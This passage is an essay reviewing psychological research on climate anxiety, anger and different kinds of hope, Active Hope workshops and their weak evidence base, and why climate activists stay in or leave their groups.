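The difference between private behaviour and public action is less certain than it looks. When the researchers used only results that controlled for participants' other characteristics, the figure for private behaviour rose to about 0.29, while the figure for public action stayed at 0.36. In the British survey, Wolstenholme and colleagues found that high anxiety raised the stated likelihood of activism and of private behaviour by similar amounts (1.1 and 1.0 standard deviations). Their measure of activism was also undemanding, since it included supporting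 disruptive protests, persuading relatives to cut emissions and joining in community projects, but not going to a protest.

In a survey of 32 countries that Wolstenholme and colleagues cite, people who were anxious about the climate did more for the environment in 24 countries but were more involved in activism in only 12. A likely reason is that people can save energy almost anywhere but can only join a protest if somebody organises one and the police tolerate it.

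Anger may be more closely tied to protest than anxiety is. In Hickman's survey, about 57% of respondents said that climate change made them angry. Rana and colleagues report that studies have linked anger about the environment with more pro-environmental behaviour, and Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that it may also protect people's mental health. By contrast, an Australian survey cited by Wolstenholme and colleagues found that people who felt more anxious or afraid took less collective action. One possible explanation is that angry people have someone to blame and protest against, such as a government or an oil company, while anxiety can be about the future in general.

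Remarks from Thompson and colleagues' focus groups fit this idea. One activist said, "When I'm angry I will fight back". A participant who was not involved in any action felt little anger, because they saw the situation as expected, and felt hopeless because they thought people could do so little about it. But only 21 people took part in these groups, and, as with anxiety, it is hard to tell whether anger leads to action or follows from it. The surveys found that activists and volunteers became angrier over their first six months in the study, so campaigning may cause anger as well as result from it.

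## Which kinds of hope lead to action

Hope seemed to make a difference for both adults and adolescents in the Finnish studies of climate distress, yet activists complain that "hopium" keeps people from acting. The findings and the complaint can both be right, because people who call themselves hopeful about the climate may be hoping for different things.

### Ojala's two kinds of hope

In 2012 the Swedish researcher Maria Ojala published a study of whether young people's hope goes with environmental action or is merely an illusion. She found both constructive hope, which rests on trust in one's own and others' ability to act, and denial hope, which rests on the belief that the problem isn't serious. Swedish teenagers with more constructive hope did more for the environment and those with more denial hope did less, according to Terra Daily's *Tom Rivett-Carnac describes stubborn optimism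 as grit* (2026).

*Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* describes three sources of constructive hope. People may trust others, such as politicians or researchers. They may accept that the problem is serious but also notice encouraging trends. Or they may have faith in what they and other people can do about it. These sources need not have the same effect, since someone who trusts politicians to deal with climate change has a reason to leave it to them.

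The benefit of acting is (*p* − *q*) × *L*, where *p* is the risk if we do nothing, *q* is the risk if we act, and *L* is the loss. This formula helps explain why it matters what people place their hope in. Denial hope makes *L* look small. Faith in our own efforts widens the gap between *p* and *q*. Confidence that others will solve the problem lowers both risks and can close the gap almost completely. Someone who is sure that engineers will fix the climate therefore has the same reason not to act as a doomer who is sure that nobody can fix it.

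Doubt also comes in more than one kind. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey of people who believed climate change was happening, which distinguished constructive doubt ("most people are unwilling to take individual action") from fatalistic doubt ("you can't fight Mother Nature"). Like constructive hope, constructive doubt was associated with more support for climate policy and more willingness to engage in politics, while fatalistic doubt was associated with less of both. Since constructive doubt is pessimism about what people will do and fatalistic doubt is close to doomism, the survey is some evidence that this pessimism and doomism have opposite links with action.

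Hope may also need some worry to lead to action. Terra Daily describes a later two-country study in which worry predicted climate-friendly behaviour better than hope did, and hope contributed mainly among people who were already worried.

### Hope that comforts without motivating

Psychologists distinguish problem-focused coping, in which people try to change a threat, from emotion-focused coping, in which they try to change how they feel about it. Hope can serve either purpose. A patient who hopes a treatment will work may keep every appointment, and hope may make the last months of an incurable disease easier to bear.

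*Is hope good for motivating collective action* (Van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen, 2019) reports three experiments, with 1,020 Americans in total, that tested which of these purposes climate hope serves. In the first, 288 people read about experts' views of the 2°C target. Half read that the world could still meet it, and the others read that this was "nearly impossible". Everyone then rated their hope, their anger at those responsible, their belief that Americans could solve the problem together, and their intention to do things such as join a protest.

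People who read the more encouraging text felt more hopeful, averaging 4.43 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.16 for the others. But they were not detectably angrier, more confident in joint action or more willing to protest. The other two experiments had the same outcome. Van Zomeren concluded in Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?* that hope makes people feel better but is "overrated" as a way of getting them to act.

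But the experiments could not have detected a small effect. In the first, the encouraging text raised hope by about 0.27 standard deviations, and hope correlated with intended action at 0.19. If that correlation were entirely causal, the text would have raised intentions by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a change that small would take roughly 12,000 participants. The results show that a short encouraging text is a poor recruiting tool, but they are weaker evidence that hope itself has no effect.

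The claim that hope served to calm people is also partly an inference. Van Zomeren and colleagues decided in advance to count a rise in hope without a rise in motivation as emotion-focused coping. The same pattern could arise if the text changed people's answers about hope and little else.

The first experiment is also relevant to the dispute over doom. Half the participants read that a central climate target was almost out of reach, and they were not detectably less willing to act than the others. They may not have fully believed the text, though, since they still averaged 4.01 out of 6 when asked whether the article had left them thinking that climate change could be solved. Most participants were also far from being activists, with intentions to act averaging only 2.63 out of 6.

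### What 46 studies found

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) pooled 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement meant taking action, intending or being willing to act, supporting policies, or looking for information. Across the studies that measured hope, its average correlation with engagement was 0.18. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56% of people with above-average hope would also be more engaged than average.

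The 95% prediction interval ran from −0.36 to 0.63, so a new study could find that hope goes with much more engagement or much less. Neither the type of engagement nor whether researchers asked about hope as a feeling or as a way of thinking explained the differences between studies. *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2023), Ojala's review, does find that hope as a way of thinking is more consistently linked to engagement than hope as a feeling. In the meta-analysis, what people were hopeful about mattered far more.

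| What people were hopeful about | Studies | Average *r* with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Taking action, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
| A climate message they had just seen | 9 | 0.26 |
| A goal or solution | 13 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| Climate change not being a serious problem, or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 |

A correlation of 0.40 means about 63% of people with above-average hope about acting would be more engaged than average. Among people with above-average denial hope, it would be 37%.

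Part of the 0.40 may come from overlap between the two measures. Someone who feels hopeful when picturing themselves at a climate march probably already likes the idea of marching and will say so when asked about their intentions. Engagement may also come before hope. All the purely correlational studies measured the two at the same time, and Ojala's review argues that collective action can produce constructive hope.

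Experiments avoid that problem. Geiger and colleagues found 33 messages or activities that researchers had used to raise hope. These increased engagement by an average *d* of 0.08, which means that a randomly chosen person who received one would be more engaged than someone who didn't about 52% of the time. The confidence interval, 0.002 to 0.17, barely excludes zero.

| What the researchers did to raise hope | Number tested | Average *d* |
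|---|---|---|
| Ran a training programme or computer simulation | 2 | 0.49 |
| Told people how they could personally make a difference | 2 | 0.18 |
| Stressed how important it is to address climate change | 6 | 0.12 |
| Said that society could address climate change | 12 | 0.05 |
| Said that conditions could stay the same if people act | 3 | −0.18 |

Only the first of these averages is statistically significant. The remaining eight messages combined several approaches and had no significant effect either.

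Most people would recognise the messages about society's ability to succeed as hopeful climate communication. These messages described new policies, solar panels or crowds at climate marches, and they neither made people noticeably more willing to act nor made them complacent. Leisgang and Schwen complained that scientists always add a note of hope, but this evidence suggests that doing so has little effect either way, at least on willingness to act in the short run.

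The evidence for training and simulation is weaker than it looks because neither study had a control group. The researchers only compared participants before and after the activity, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Still, a course that takes hours and teaches people how to do something plausibly has more effect than reading a paragraph on a screen.

The negative result for "conditions could stay the same" is also hard to interpret because the comparison groups read about the severe damage that would follow if nobody acted. That warning may have motivated them, in which case the reassuring version did no harm. The alarming text in the 63-country experiment had a similar advantage in getting people to share a post.

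One of the pooled studies is relevant to Mann's advice to pair urgency with agency. Armbruster and colleagues combined a warning about losses with information on how action could help. This worked better than any other combination they tried, although it made people less hopeful than the same information paired with talk of gains. Witte's model of frightening messages predicts that result, but a single study is weak evidence for a general rule.

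### Hope as a by-product

A message that raises hope less can increase engagement more. Geiger and colleagues suggest that hope may accompany successful messages without causing their effect. Suppose a council announces that it will read every resident's comment before voting on a new bus lane. A resident hears this, feels more hopeful and writes in. She may have written because she now believes her comment counts. In that case, she would have written even if she had felt no more hopeful.

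Comparing the experiments can't settle whether hope was responsible for the rise in engagement, because they differed in many other respects. The average effects are consistent with that explanation. The messages raised hope by an average *d* of 0.31, and multiplying that by the correlation of 0.18 gives an expected effect on engagement of 0.06, close to the 0.08 that the experiments found. But if hope were responsible, the messages that raised it most should also have raised engagement most. That pattern appeared only because of one unusual result, from a study without a control group in which both rose a great deal. Without that study, the pattern disappeared, and the slope was even slightly negative.

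Van Zomeren's first experiment supports the by-product explanation. Hope correlated weakly with intending to act (0.19), while participants' belief that they could contribute to a joint effort correlated much more strongly (0.46). Hopeful people tended to hold that belief too. The published correlations imply that among people who held it equally strongly, those with more hope intended to act slightly less (about −0.11). Believing that Americans as a group could succeed also predicted intentions less strongly (0.30) than believing in one's own contribution. People apparently need to think that they can make a difference to the joint effort, though they don't need to think it would fail without them.

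Other findings suggest that hope can contribute to action. Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren studied issues other than climate change and found that belief in the group's power predicted collective action only when people were also hopeful. People might therefore need hope before other motives can work. *All Hearts and Minds on Deck* (2023) reports "suggestive evidence" from a US survey that hope motivates action, though the researchers were exploring many possible predictors rather than testing a prior hypothesis. In *Hope in the Climate Crisis* (2025), O'Callaghan, Bhullar and colleagues announced a new review of hopeful messages and wrote that the effectiveness of such messages "remains unclear".

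The largest gap in the research is on people who are already active. Of the 46 pooled studies, only one sampled climate activists. Most of the others surveyed students or the general public, who tend to be somewhat concerned but not very engaged. Ojala's theory is that hope lets people face bad news for years without turning away, but only three of the 24 experiments measured engagement after a delay.

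### Hope that somebody else will solve it

Confidence in technology is a common form of climate hope, but a survey of scientists published in *Environmental Research Letters* in October 2026 links it to taking less climate action. Fabian Dablander of the London School of Economics and colleagues received answers from 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. They used the term techno-optimists for respondents who believed that "advances in technology will largely solve the problems caused by climate change" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *"Tech Optimism" Vs. Realistic Hope*). A little over a quarter agreed with the statement and 44% disagreed (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Tech-optimistic scientists are less likely to act on climate*).

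Techno-optimists were 23% less likely than sceptical colleagues to take civic action, such as signing petitions or demonstrating, and 18% less likely to make large changes to their own lives, such as flying less. These are relative differences, so if 30 in every 100 sceptics signed a petition, about 23 in every 100 techno-optimists would. An earlier draft, *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions*, reported differences of 28% and 20%, so their size depends somewhat on the analysis.

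The survey's share of techno-optimists may not hold for scientists in general. The researchers sent about 250,000 emails, according to UC San Diego, so fewer than 4% of those they contacted replied. Scientists already involved in climate action may have been more willing to respond. Ball quotes the finding that climate scientists were as prone to techno-optimism as other scientists.

The survey doesn't show that faith in technology makes scientists passive. Techno-optimism was more common among scientists with right-wing views, who may be less inclined to join climate protests for other reasons. Some scientists may also have settled on an optimistic view because it excused them from giving up flying.

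Experiments by Bastiaan Rutjens provide some evidence that optimism about science affects behaviour. Students read a newspaper article that either celebrated scientific progress, including new technologies to combat climate change, or played it down. Those who read about rapid progress were less likely to behave in environmentally friendly ways, according to AXA Research Fund's *Is science always the environment's best friends?* (2015). Because the researchers compared two opposite articles, part of the difference may come from the gloomier article motivating students to act.

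Techno-optimists may reply that better batteries achieve more than protest and personal sacrifice. Anderson (2026), in *Technological Optimism and the Unspoken Abandonment of Paris*, discusses similar objections, including that there are few historical examples of deliberate, large-scale changes in how people live, and that demanding such changes could make climate policy lose its democratic support. The survey can't show whether technology will be enough, because that depends on engineering and politics. But new technology spreads faster when governments support it, so even people who trust technology alone have a reason to campaign for that support.

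A study of more than 60,000 people in 23 countries, published in *Global Environmental Change*, seems to conflict with Ojala's work, but it appears to define "constructive hope" differently. The newsletter Whole People summarises the study as showing that the more hope people feel, the less they do, and attributes this to "constructive hope". By the newsletter's account, that term meant believing that governments, companies or scientists will fix the problem, which resembles techno-optimism and covers at most one of Ojala's three sources of constructive hope. People with what the newsletter calls "hopeful agency", the belief that they could make a difference themselves, were more likely to cycle, eat less meat and support climate policies.

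The newsletter's summary therefore contradicts its headline. It also gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how much either kind of hope mattered. If the newsletter's definitions are accurate, the study found, like the rest of the research, that people who hoped others would act did less themselves, while those who were hopeful about their own part did more.

### Where hope about acting comes from

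Short messages barely raise engagement, so researchers have begun to look for other sources of hope about acting. *With a little help from my friends* (2025) examines practical and emotional support from other people. In an online survey of 887 people, those who received more of either kind of support were more willing to take civic action, and their greater hope about acting statistically accounted for the link.

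The second study took place outside the laboratory, with 84 environmental educators and 520 of their contacts. The researchers asked the educators how much support they had given and the contacts how much they had received. Contacts whose educator reported giving more support felt more hopeful about acting. Since this result relies on the educators' reports, it can't be explained by cheerful contacts remembering more help and also feeling more hopeful. But educators may have given most of their help to people who already seemed eager.

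Australians in *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change* often said they drew hope from seeing other people who "care", who are "listening" and who are "changing their ways". But people who feel encouraged by others don't necessarily join them, and learning how many compatriots were worried had little effect in the 63-country experiment. A friend who offers to come along to a first meeting also gives practical help that a statistic about public opinion doesn't.

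### What to make of "be hopeful"

Someone who tells a frightened friend to "be hopeful" could mean "feel better", "expect a good outcome" or "find something you can do". Feeling better may be worthwhile for its own sake, since hope is generally associated with wellbeing, but there is little sign that it makes people act. Telling people to expect a good outcome asks them to change how likely they think it is, and evidence about what motivates people is not a reason to do that.

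The third is the most useful advice, and a pessimist can follow it without pretending to be optimistic. A renter who expects severe warming might join neighbours pressing their landlord to insulate the building, or the council to open a cool room before the next heatwave. In *Hope as an enabler of climate change adaptation*, Mortreux, Barnett and colleagues (2025) argue that hope can lead people to prepare in this way when they can identify a goal and a route to it, though their model is theoretical.

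The renter does not need to feel hopeful before going to the first meeting. If Ojala is right that collective action can produce constructive hope, the feeling may come later. If it never does, the research gives her little reason to think her work is less effective without it.

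## How Active Hope works and what evidence supports it

The renter who joins her neighbours without feeling hopeful is practising something close to Active Hope, which means choosing a direction and acting on it, whatever the odds. Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism and lifelong activist, and Chris Johnstone, a British doctor who specialised in behaviour change and addiction, set out the idea in their 2012 book *Active Hope*. It grew out of workshops that Macy began in the late 1970s. Many of the people who first took up the workshops feared nuclear war, so the method began with a danger that could end humanity rather than one that worsens by tenths of a degree, as climate change does.

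### From despair work to Active Hope

In the 1970s Macy took her two children to a symposium run by the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau. The exhibits overwhelmed her, and she spent about a year in despair, as the environmental scholar Stephanie Kaza recalls in Mind & Life Podcast's *Systems Change* (2026). In an account published by the Association for Humanistic Psychology, Macy said she found it intolerable to treat such anguish as a disguised private problem, for example by asking a woman how things were with her husband.

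More than a year later, she chaired a week-long seminar on planetary survival at the University of Notre Dame. The academics had brought papers, but Macy opened by speaking personally and, by Kaza's account, asked the others what they really felt. She wrote up what she learned in a pamphlet on "despair work". Activists in Europe, where the United States planned to station new nuclear missiles, photocopied it and passed it on. Many thousands of people attended workshops in the early 1980s, according to the Work That Reconnects Network's *From Despair to Empowerment*, and in 1983 Macy published a handbook for people who wanted to run them. She later renamed the method the Work That Reconnects because it aims to restore people's sense of connection with one another and with the rest of life.

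Johnstone met Macy at a training week in Scotland in 1989 and later ran workshops himself. In 2008 they began discussing how to reach people who would never attend a workshop, which led to *Active Hope*.

They were more pessimistic by the time they revised the book in 2022. Johnstone told the Mind & Life Podcast that the first edition had suggested people might prevent a catastrophic collapse if they acted in time, but ten years later the authors thought one was already unfolding. They also rewrote their account of the "Great Turning", their name for a shift from an industrial society committed to growth to one that sustains life, because many people had told Johnstone it sounded like a fairy tale. The practice stayed much the same, as one would expect of a method that doesn't depend on the odds of success. But this also means that bad news about the climate can't count against the method,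 so any evidence has to come from its effects on the people who use it.

### Expecting and desiring

*Defining Active Hope in a Changing World* (Macy and Johnstone, 2012) separates two meanings of "hope". Hoping for something can mean thinking it reasonably likely, or only wanting it. One example is Jane, who saw the wrecking of the world as inevitable and asked, "What's the point of doing anything if it won't change what we're heading for?" Jane expected nothing good, but when someone asked what she would like to happen, she described it without hesitation.

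People can wait for somebody else to bring about what they want, which the authors call passive hope, or they can take part. Active Hope has three steps:

1. Take a clear view of reality.
2. Identify what you hope for, as a direction you want things to move in or a value you want to see expressed.
3. Take a step in that direction.

Someone who lives beside a polluted river might accept that it will probably get worse, decide they want fish to return, and start testing the water.

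Macy and Johnstone write that this "doesn't require our optimism", and they are right that people don't need to expect success before they act. As the formula (*p* − *q*) × *L* shows, an effort can be worthwhile at very poor odds if it improves them. But Macy and Johnstone also recommend focusing on intention "rather than weighing our chances". Jane wanted to know whether anything she did would make a difference, and knowing what she longs for doesn't answer that.

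Macy and Johnstone could reply that Jane can't be sure her efforts would be useless, or that acting on her values is worthwhile even if her efforts are useless. The second step leaves room for the reply about values. Johnstone seems to prefer the reply about uncertainty, since he told the podcast that people who hope for the Great Turning should ask how they can make it "more likely", which means the odds of success matter again.

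Unlike Ojala's constructive hope, Active Hope doesn't require people to trust that they or others can make a difference, so studies that link constructive hope with engagement don't directly support Active Hope.

### What happens in a workshop

A workshop can last two hours or several days and moves through four stages. Shayontoni Ghosh, who runs workshops in India, described them on the Mind & Life Podcast.

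The first stage is gratitude. After agreeing to keep what they hear confidential, participants may form a circle and take turns saying what they feel grateful for, what motivates them and what still gives them hope. Facilitators start with gratitude because they think it steadies people for the stages that follow.

Participants then turn to what Macy called honouring our pain for the world. Often they work in pairs, and one person completes a sentence such as "When I consider the condition of our world, I think things are getting..." while the other listens without interrupting. In a more intense exercise, the Truth Mandala, the group sits around a circle containing a stone, dead leaves, a stick and an empty bowl, which stand for fear, sorrow, anger and emptiness. Anyone may step in, pick up an object and speak about that feeling, and the others say only that they have heard. Afterwards the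 facilitator points out that each feeling has another side, such as the love that underlies grief.

In "Seeing with new eyes", participants look at the world from an unfamiliar point of view. In the Council of All Beings, each person speaks for another living thing. Someone who chose a hawk might describe roads spreading across its hunting ground. Phoebe Tickell, a scientist whom Macy mentored, has adapted this exercise for public decisions, and residents of the Norwegian town of Oppdal have been using it to discuss what to build there.

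In the last stage, going forth, participants decide what to do. Each might choose the smallest action they could take at home, at work or in their community, and tell the group about it. Active Hope's free online course also teaches planning and ways to prevent burnout.

### Why sharing distress might lead to action

Johnstone and Macy argue in the 2022 edition that distress works like the discomfort of feeling cold, which prompts us to put on a jacket. They claim that people who suppress grief and alarm lose a warning that their society is going wrong, and also lose energy, because holding feelings down is tiring. Macy called the result psychic numbing, and in Tricycle's *Greatest Danger* she compared it to a cut nerve.

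Speaking openly is supposed to reverse this. People feel livelier and discover that others share their fears. They also absorb news they had known only as a fact, much as mourners gradually accept a death. Finally, they come to see themselves as part of a larger living whole, so acting for it no longer feels like a sacrifice. Macy thought people needed permission to feel what they already felt, in company and without being told to stay upbeat, according to Mongabay's *Joanna Macy, author and teacher who turned despair into connection and agency* (2025).

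The easiest claim to test is that people do more after discovering that others share their fears. Researchers could ask participants before and after a workshop how many of their colleagues share their fears, then check whether those whose estimates rose most went on to do more. Reading how many people in their country were worried had little effect on participants in the 63-country experiment, but hearing ten colleagues admit their fears aloud may have a stronger effect.

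To test the claim about energy, researchers would need to define energy, perhaps as tiredness or hours spent campaigning. They could then randomly assign some people to talk about their climate fears and others to talk for as long about something neutral. In *Gaian psychology in practice*, Johnstone cites a 1986 experiment by James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall, in which students who wrote about past traumas later visited the campus health centre less often. This offers some support for voicing distress, but the students wrote about events that were over, and the experiment did not measure whether they became more active.

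Psychic numbing is harder to test. Most people score low on measures of climate anxiety, which could mean that they are numb or that they aren't very distressed. If calm people count as numb and upset people count as having woken up, no survey could contradict the theory. Researchers would need a sign of numbness that is independent of how distressed people say they are.

The order of the stages matters too. Finnish adolescents generally did less for the environment after their distress rose, except when they were hopeful and trusted society. Stirring up pain could therefore discourage people who arrive with little hope or trust in society. Macy's answer is to begin with gratitude, and a trial could test whether that helps by omitting the gratitude stage for some groups.

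### What the studies found

Ghosh told the podcast that at the end of each workshop, Ghosh thinks "this work works every time". But facilitators see people at the end of a moving day, and little in the research confirms their impression. There appears to be no randomised trial of Active Hope or the Work That Reconnects.

Johnstone followed up people who had attended his residential workshops and, more recently, surveyed people who had finished the online course. For *Exploring the effects of Joanna Macy’s "The Work that Reconnects" (WTR)*, Landaeta Farizo (2023) interviewed people who had attended an intensive retreat in Chile. In *No one talks about it*, Pigott, Nuuttila and colleagues (2024) describe workshops they organised for academics using Macy's four stages. Two other studies offer less direct evidence. *MINDhEARTH* (Scafuto, Conversano and colleagues, 2025) tested a school course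 that combined mindfulness with ideas from Macy's work, and *The Seeds We Sow* (Wamsler, 2026) studied a Buddhist online course that also asks people to face their pain about the planet and then act.

| Programme | Who supplied the results | Comparison group | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential workshops, 1992–93 (Johnstone) | 31 of 40 participants | None | One year later |
| Active Hope online course (Mind & Life Podcast) | Over 400 people who finished | None | After the course |
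| Retreat in Chile, 2019 (Landaeta Farizo) | 6 participants | None | After the retreat |
| Workshops for academics, 2022–23 (Pigott and colleagues) | 10 participants | None | After the workshops |
| Italian school course, 2023–24 (Scafuto and colleagues) | 211 pupils | Similar classes, not randomly assigned | Before and after |
| Buddhist online course, 2023–24 (Wamsler) | 868 participants | None | Before and after |

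More than 90% of those who answered Johnstone said the workshop had strengthened their feeling that they could make a difference, and over half said it had done so "quite a lot" or "very deeply". Even if none of the nine people who didn't reply felt this way, the figure would still be at least 70%. A bigger problem is that participants were reporting to the man who had run the workshop. Johnstone also asked how people felt, not what they had done in the year since. He acknowledges that he did the study more out of curiosity than for academic rigour.

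He did ask about harm, and six of the 31 respondents reported some, though three of them called it slight. One woman rated the workshop both very deeply harmful and very deeply healing. It brought up personal grief, and she left early and later went into therapy. Nobody said that their feelings about the world had traumatised them. The missing replies matter more here, because someone who had a terrible time may be less likely to return a questionnaire. If all nine people who didn't reply had felt harmed, the total would be 15 of 40.

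Over 90% of the roughly 400 people who finished the online course and answered its survey reported more motivation and a stronger belief that they could make a difference. But the respondents were only about 3% of the more than 12,000 people who have taken up the course, and people it didn't help were probably less likely to finish.

The Swansea workshops show more clearly how sharing feelings might lead to action. One researcher there had said that nobody in the department talked about the climate crisis, "let alone their feelings". At the pilot, participants sat in a circle and completed a sentence about their greatest fear for the future. They could speak only about how they felt, not propose solutions, while the others listened. Some were relieved to learn that colleagues cared as much as they did. The organisers, who took part themselves, say they have since felt bolder about raising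 the subject in university committees and grant panels. This change in behaviour was reported by the people who designed the project. Pigott and colleagues acknowledge that they used no formal research method, and a couple of participants dropped out after the first day.

The six people in Chile also said they had changed their behavior by taking more responsibility for nature and using at work what they had learned at the retreat. However, some had gone there to learn new methods.

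Only the Italian study had a comparison group. Pupils who took the nine-session course became about 0.3 standard deviations happier than pupils in similar classes. But their sense of connection with nature, which is central to Macy's work, did not rise detectably more. The happiness result is also uncertain. Scafuto and colleagues tested 13 outcomes. Three were statistically significant by the usual threshold, but none would remain so after a strict correction for the number of tests. They also excluded 58 of the 211 pupils as statistical outliers. Teachers had volunteered their classes for the course, so those classes may have differed from the start.

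In Wamsler's much larger study, about 60% of participants reported more resilience and less climate anxiety after the seven-week Buddhist course. But if people's anxiety just drifted up and down, close to half would improve without any help, and more than half might if they tended to enrol when they felt especially bad. Participants also said they found it hard to apply what they learned to their climate and sustainability work.

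The evidence for other climate distress programmes is little better. In 2021, *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* found only two studies that evaluated such a programme. In 2024, *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change* covered 24 programmes described outside the academic literature, and none reported a formal evaluation method.

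A better test would not be very difficult. If 200 people applied for a workshop, organisers could randomly choose 100 to attend now and ask the rest to wait six months, then compare how many hours each group spent on climate work in the meantime. A trial of that size would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* (Glynn, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned teenagers at an Irish school to test a different programme, so trials in this field are feasible.

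### Spiritual premises and willing participants

Johnstone and Macy write that when we experience pain for the world, "the world is feeling through us". In their view, the suffering of other beings distresses us because the separation between us and them is an illusion. But people also cry over characters in novels, who don't exist and so can't be part of the same living whole. Landaeta Farizo goes further and concludes from six interviews that a person's identity extends beyond the body, but the interviews show only that people felt this.

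Sceptics can still use the exercises. Speaking for a hawk requires only imagination, and the three steps of Active Hope don't mention a larger self. It is an open question whether the workshops would be as effective without the spiritual ideas. Tickell ran many Active Hope workshops but found that they emphasised grief and despair too much to have the effect she wanted inside institutions. Her version for councils and companies includes more time for imagining different futures and turns grief into empathy for other people and species.

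Facilitators have also heard that the work is only for rich white people. Ghosh replies that it is for everyone, but that facilitators must adapt it. Some communities are already so close to nature that participants wonder what they could learn from the workshop. In places where police might arrest people for criticising the government, organisers can't openly advertise a workshop as preparation for dissent.

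These differences make it risky to generalise from enthusiastic participants. The University of East Anglia offered its Active Hope course to students and researchers, and quotes several who found it transformative, including two who volunteered to help run it. Their benefits might have come from any supportive group. People who dislike rituals or talking about their feelings may gain much less, though a voluntary course only needs to help those who choose it.

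### Whether feeling replaces strategy

In the University of St Andrews' *Active Hope in the Climate Crisis*, a reader, Madighan Ryan, describes sighing with relief at the book's chapter on time. The chapter suggested that activism can have effects long after the activist stops looking for them, and Ryan concluded, "I have not failed to produce results or to be an adequate activist."

That thought may be healthy for someone who expects every protest to change a law. But Johnstone and Macy themselves say that a system stays on course by detecting when it has strayed. Disappointing results are one sign that a campaign has strayed. A campaigner who stops looking for results may feel much better while repeating a tactic that doesn't work.

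Macy's defenders can answer that she developed the method among activists, many of whom already had plans and needed the strength to carry them out. Participants are also asked to make a definite commitment in the going-forth stage. Macy and Johnstone deliberately leave the choice of action open because people have different skills and care about different things.

This division of labour is reasonable as long as participants compare their options before choosing one. The person beside the polluted river could collect litter every weekend or press the regulator to stop a sewage company from polluting it. Either would complete the three steps, but litter-picking is easier to promise at the end of an emotional afternoon. To choose well, they need to ask how much each option would improve the river's chances and what it would require of them. Intention can get them to act even when the odds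 are poor, but they still have to compare the odds to decide what to do. They can do this in Active Hope's first step, taking a clear view of reality, which can include finding out how other people have cleaned up their rivers.

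## How activist groups continue without expecting to win

In 2009 campaigners called the Copenhagen climate summit the last chance to prevent dangerous warming. The summit drew record numbers of activists, but it failed. The movement was left demoralised and recovered only in the run-up to the 2015 Paris summit, as de Moor recounts in *Postapocalyptic narratives in climate activism* (2021). Organisers were careful to call Paris a stepping stone rather than a last chance.

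Other activists concluded from the Copenhagen summit that it was already too late. In *Post-Apocalyptic Environmentalism*, Cassegård and Thörn describe a new kind of activism that became influential afterwards. Unlike apocalyptic environmentalists, who warn of a catastrophe in order to prevent it, post-apocalyptic environmentalists treat it as already under way or impossible to stop. They are not doomers as long as they still see a point in acting.

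Some groups barely act in the usual sense. Dark Mountain, a collective of writers and artists discussed by Cassegård and Thörn, helps people come to terms with loss. *After We Stop Pretending*, an insider's account, describes a man from Manchester who demanded his money back because the group's festival had offered no new plan for the environmental movement. The insider eventually decided that Dark Mountain "wasn't the place from which to 'do' anything". Most climate groups do want to act, so their members need a reason to continue that doesn't depend on winning.

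### Duty, complicity, companions and harm

De Moor interviewed activists in Malmö, Hamburg, Antwerp, Bristol and Manchester between 2017 and 2020. Most alternated between thinking they could still prevent catastrophe and thinking they couldn't. One Bristol campaigner was working to bring the region to zero carbon by 2030 and considered this necessary, but said, "I believe it is not going to happen."

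Some activists carry on out of a sense of duty. For *Radical Hope*, Stuart (2020) interviewed 25 British members of Extinction Rebellion (XR), many of whom said they had lost hope of stopping climate change. Several tried not to think about whether they would succeed, and one said that what mattered was "doing the right thing now".

A related motive is refusing to be complicit in the harm. A parent told Stuart, "I can't consciously doom the next generation." For *‘Courage without the certainty of a happy ending’*, Giæver and Russell (2024) interviewed 30 activists, mostly from XR. Many felt they had to atone for living comfortably in places that climate change has hardly touched.

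Loyalty to companions is a more immediate motive. A Swedish activist said that people who break the law in protests become unpopular and need a local team whose members look after one another afterwards. Friendships within the team are valuable even if the protest changes nothing.

Finally, many activists want to reduce harm. "There will always be something left to save," one told Stuart. This motive still depends on some smaller success, because activists have to believe that their efforts save something. The other three motives could survive even if action made no difference.

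### Who stays and who leaves

Studies of only current activists can't show which motives keep people involved, because those who left may have had the same ones. In *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026) interviewed current and former activists in California in 2022. All were volunteers aged 18 to 33. The table shows how many mentioned each reason for staying or obstacle to staying.

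| What they mentioned | Still active (18 people) | Had left (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasons for staying* | | |
| A sense of community | 17 | 16 |
| Acting because it is right, successful or not | 9 | 9 |
| Training or mentoring by other members | 10 | 2 |
| *Obstacles* | | |
| Burnout or overwork | 14 | 9 |
| Disagreement with the group's strategy | 3 | 9 |
| Lack of community | 3 | 8 |
| Doomism | 1 | 6 |
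| Conflict between members | 0 | 5 |
| Losing campaigns | 4 | 1 |

A sense of duty was equally common among those who stayed and those who left, so it evidently isn't enough to keep people. Nearly everyone valued community too, but about half of those who left had found it lacking. Doomism was more common among those who left, which fits the fear that despair drives activists away. But the researchers compared 61 reasons and obstacles in only 35 people, so a few differences this large could be due to chance. Those who left were also giving their reasons afterwards, and some may have lost hope only after they stopped going to meetings.

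Castiglione and colleagues put more weight on collective efficacy, which 94% of current activists and 53% of former ones mentioned in some form. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the figures are inconsistent. The paper's table shows that 10 of the 17 former activists (59%) mentioned one particular belief of the four in this category, which is more than the 53% reported for the whole category. Former activists were also more likely than current ones to mention each of the four beliefs.

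*Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 current and 13 former members of XR in Sweden. Both groups doubted that their protests worked. Those who stayed cared more about small gains, such as reaching people who had never been active, or pointed to movements that had struggled for years before a sudden breakthrough. Some said doubts bothered them less as their sense of duty grew. Many who left had good friends in XR, but they had joined mainly to achieve something and no longer thought XR could.

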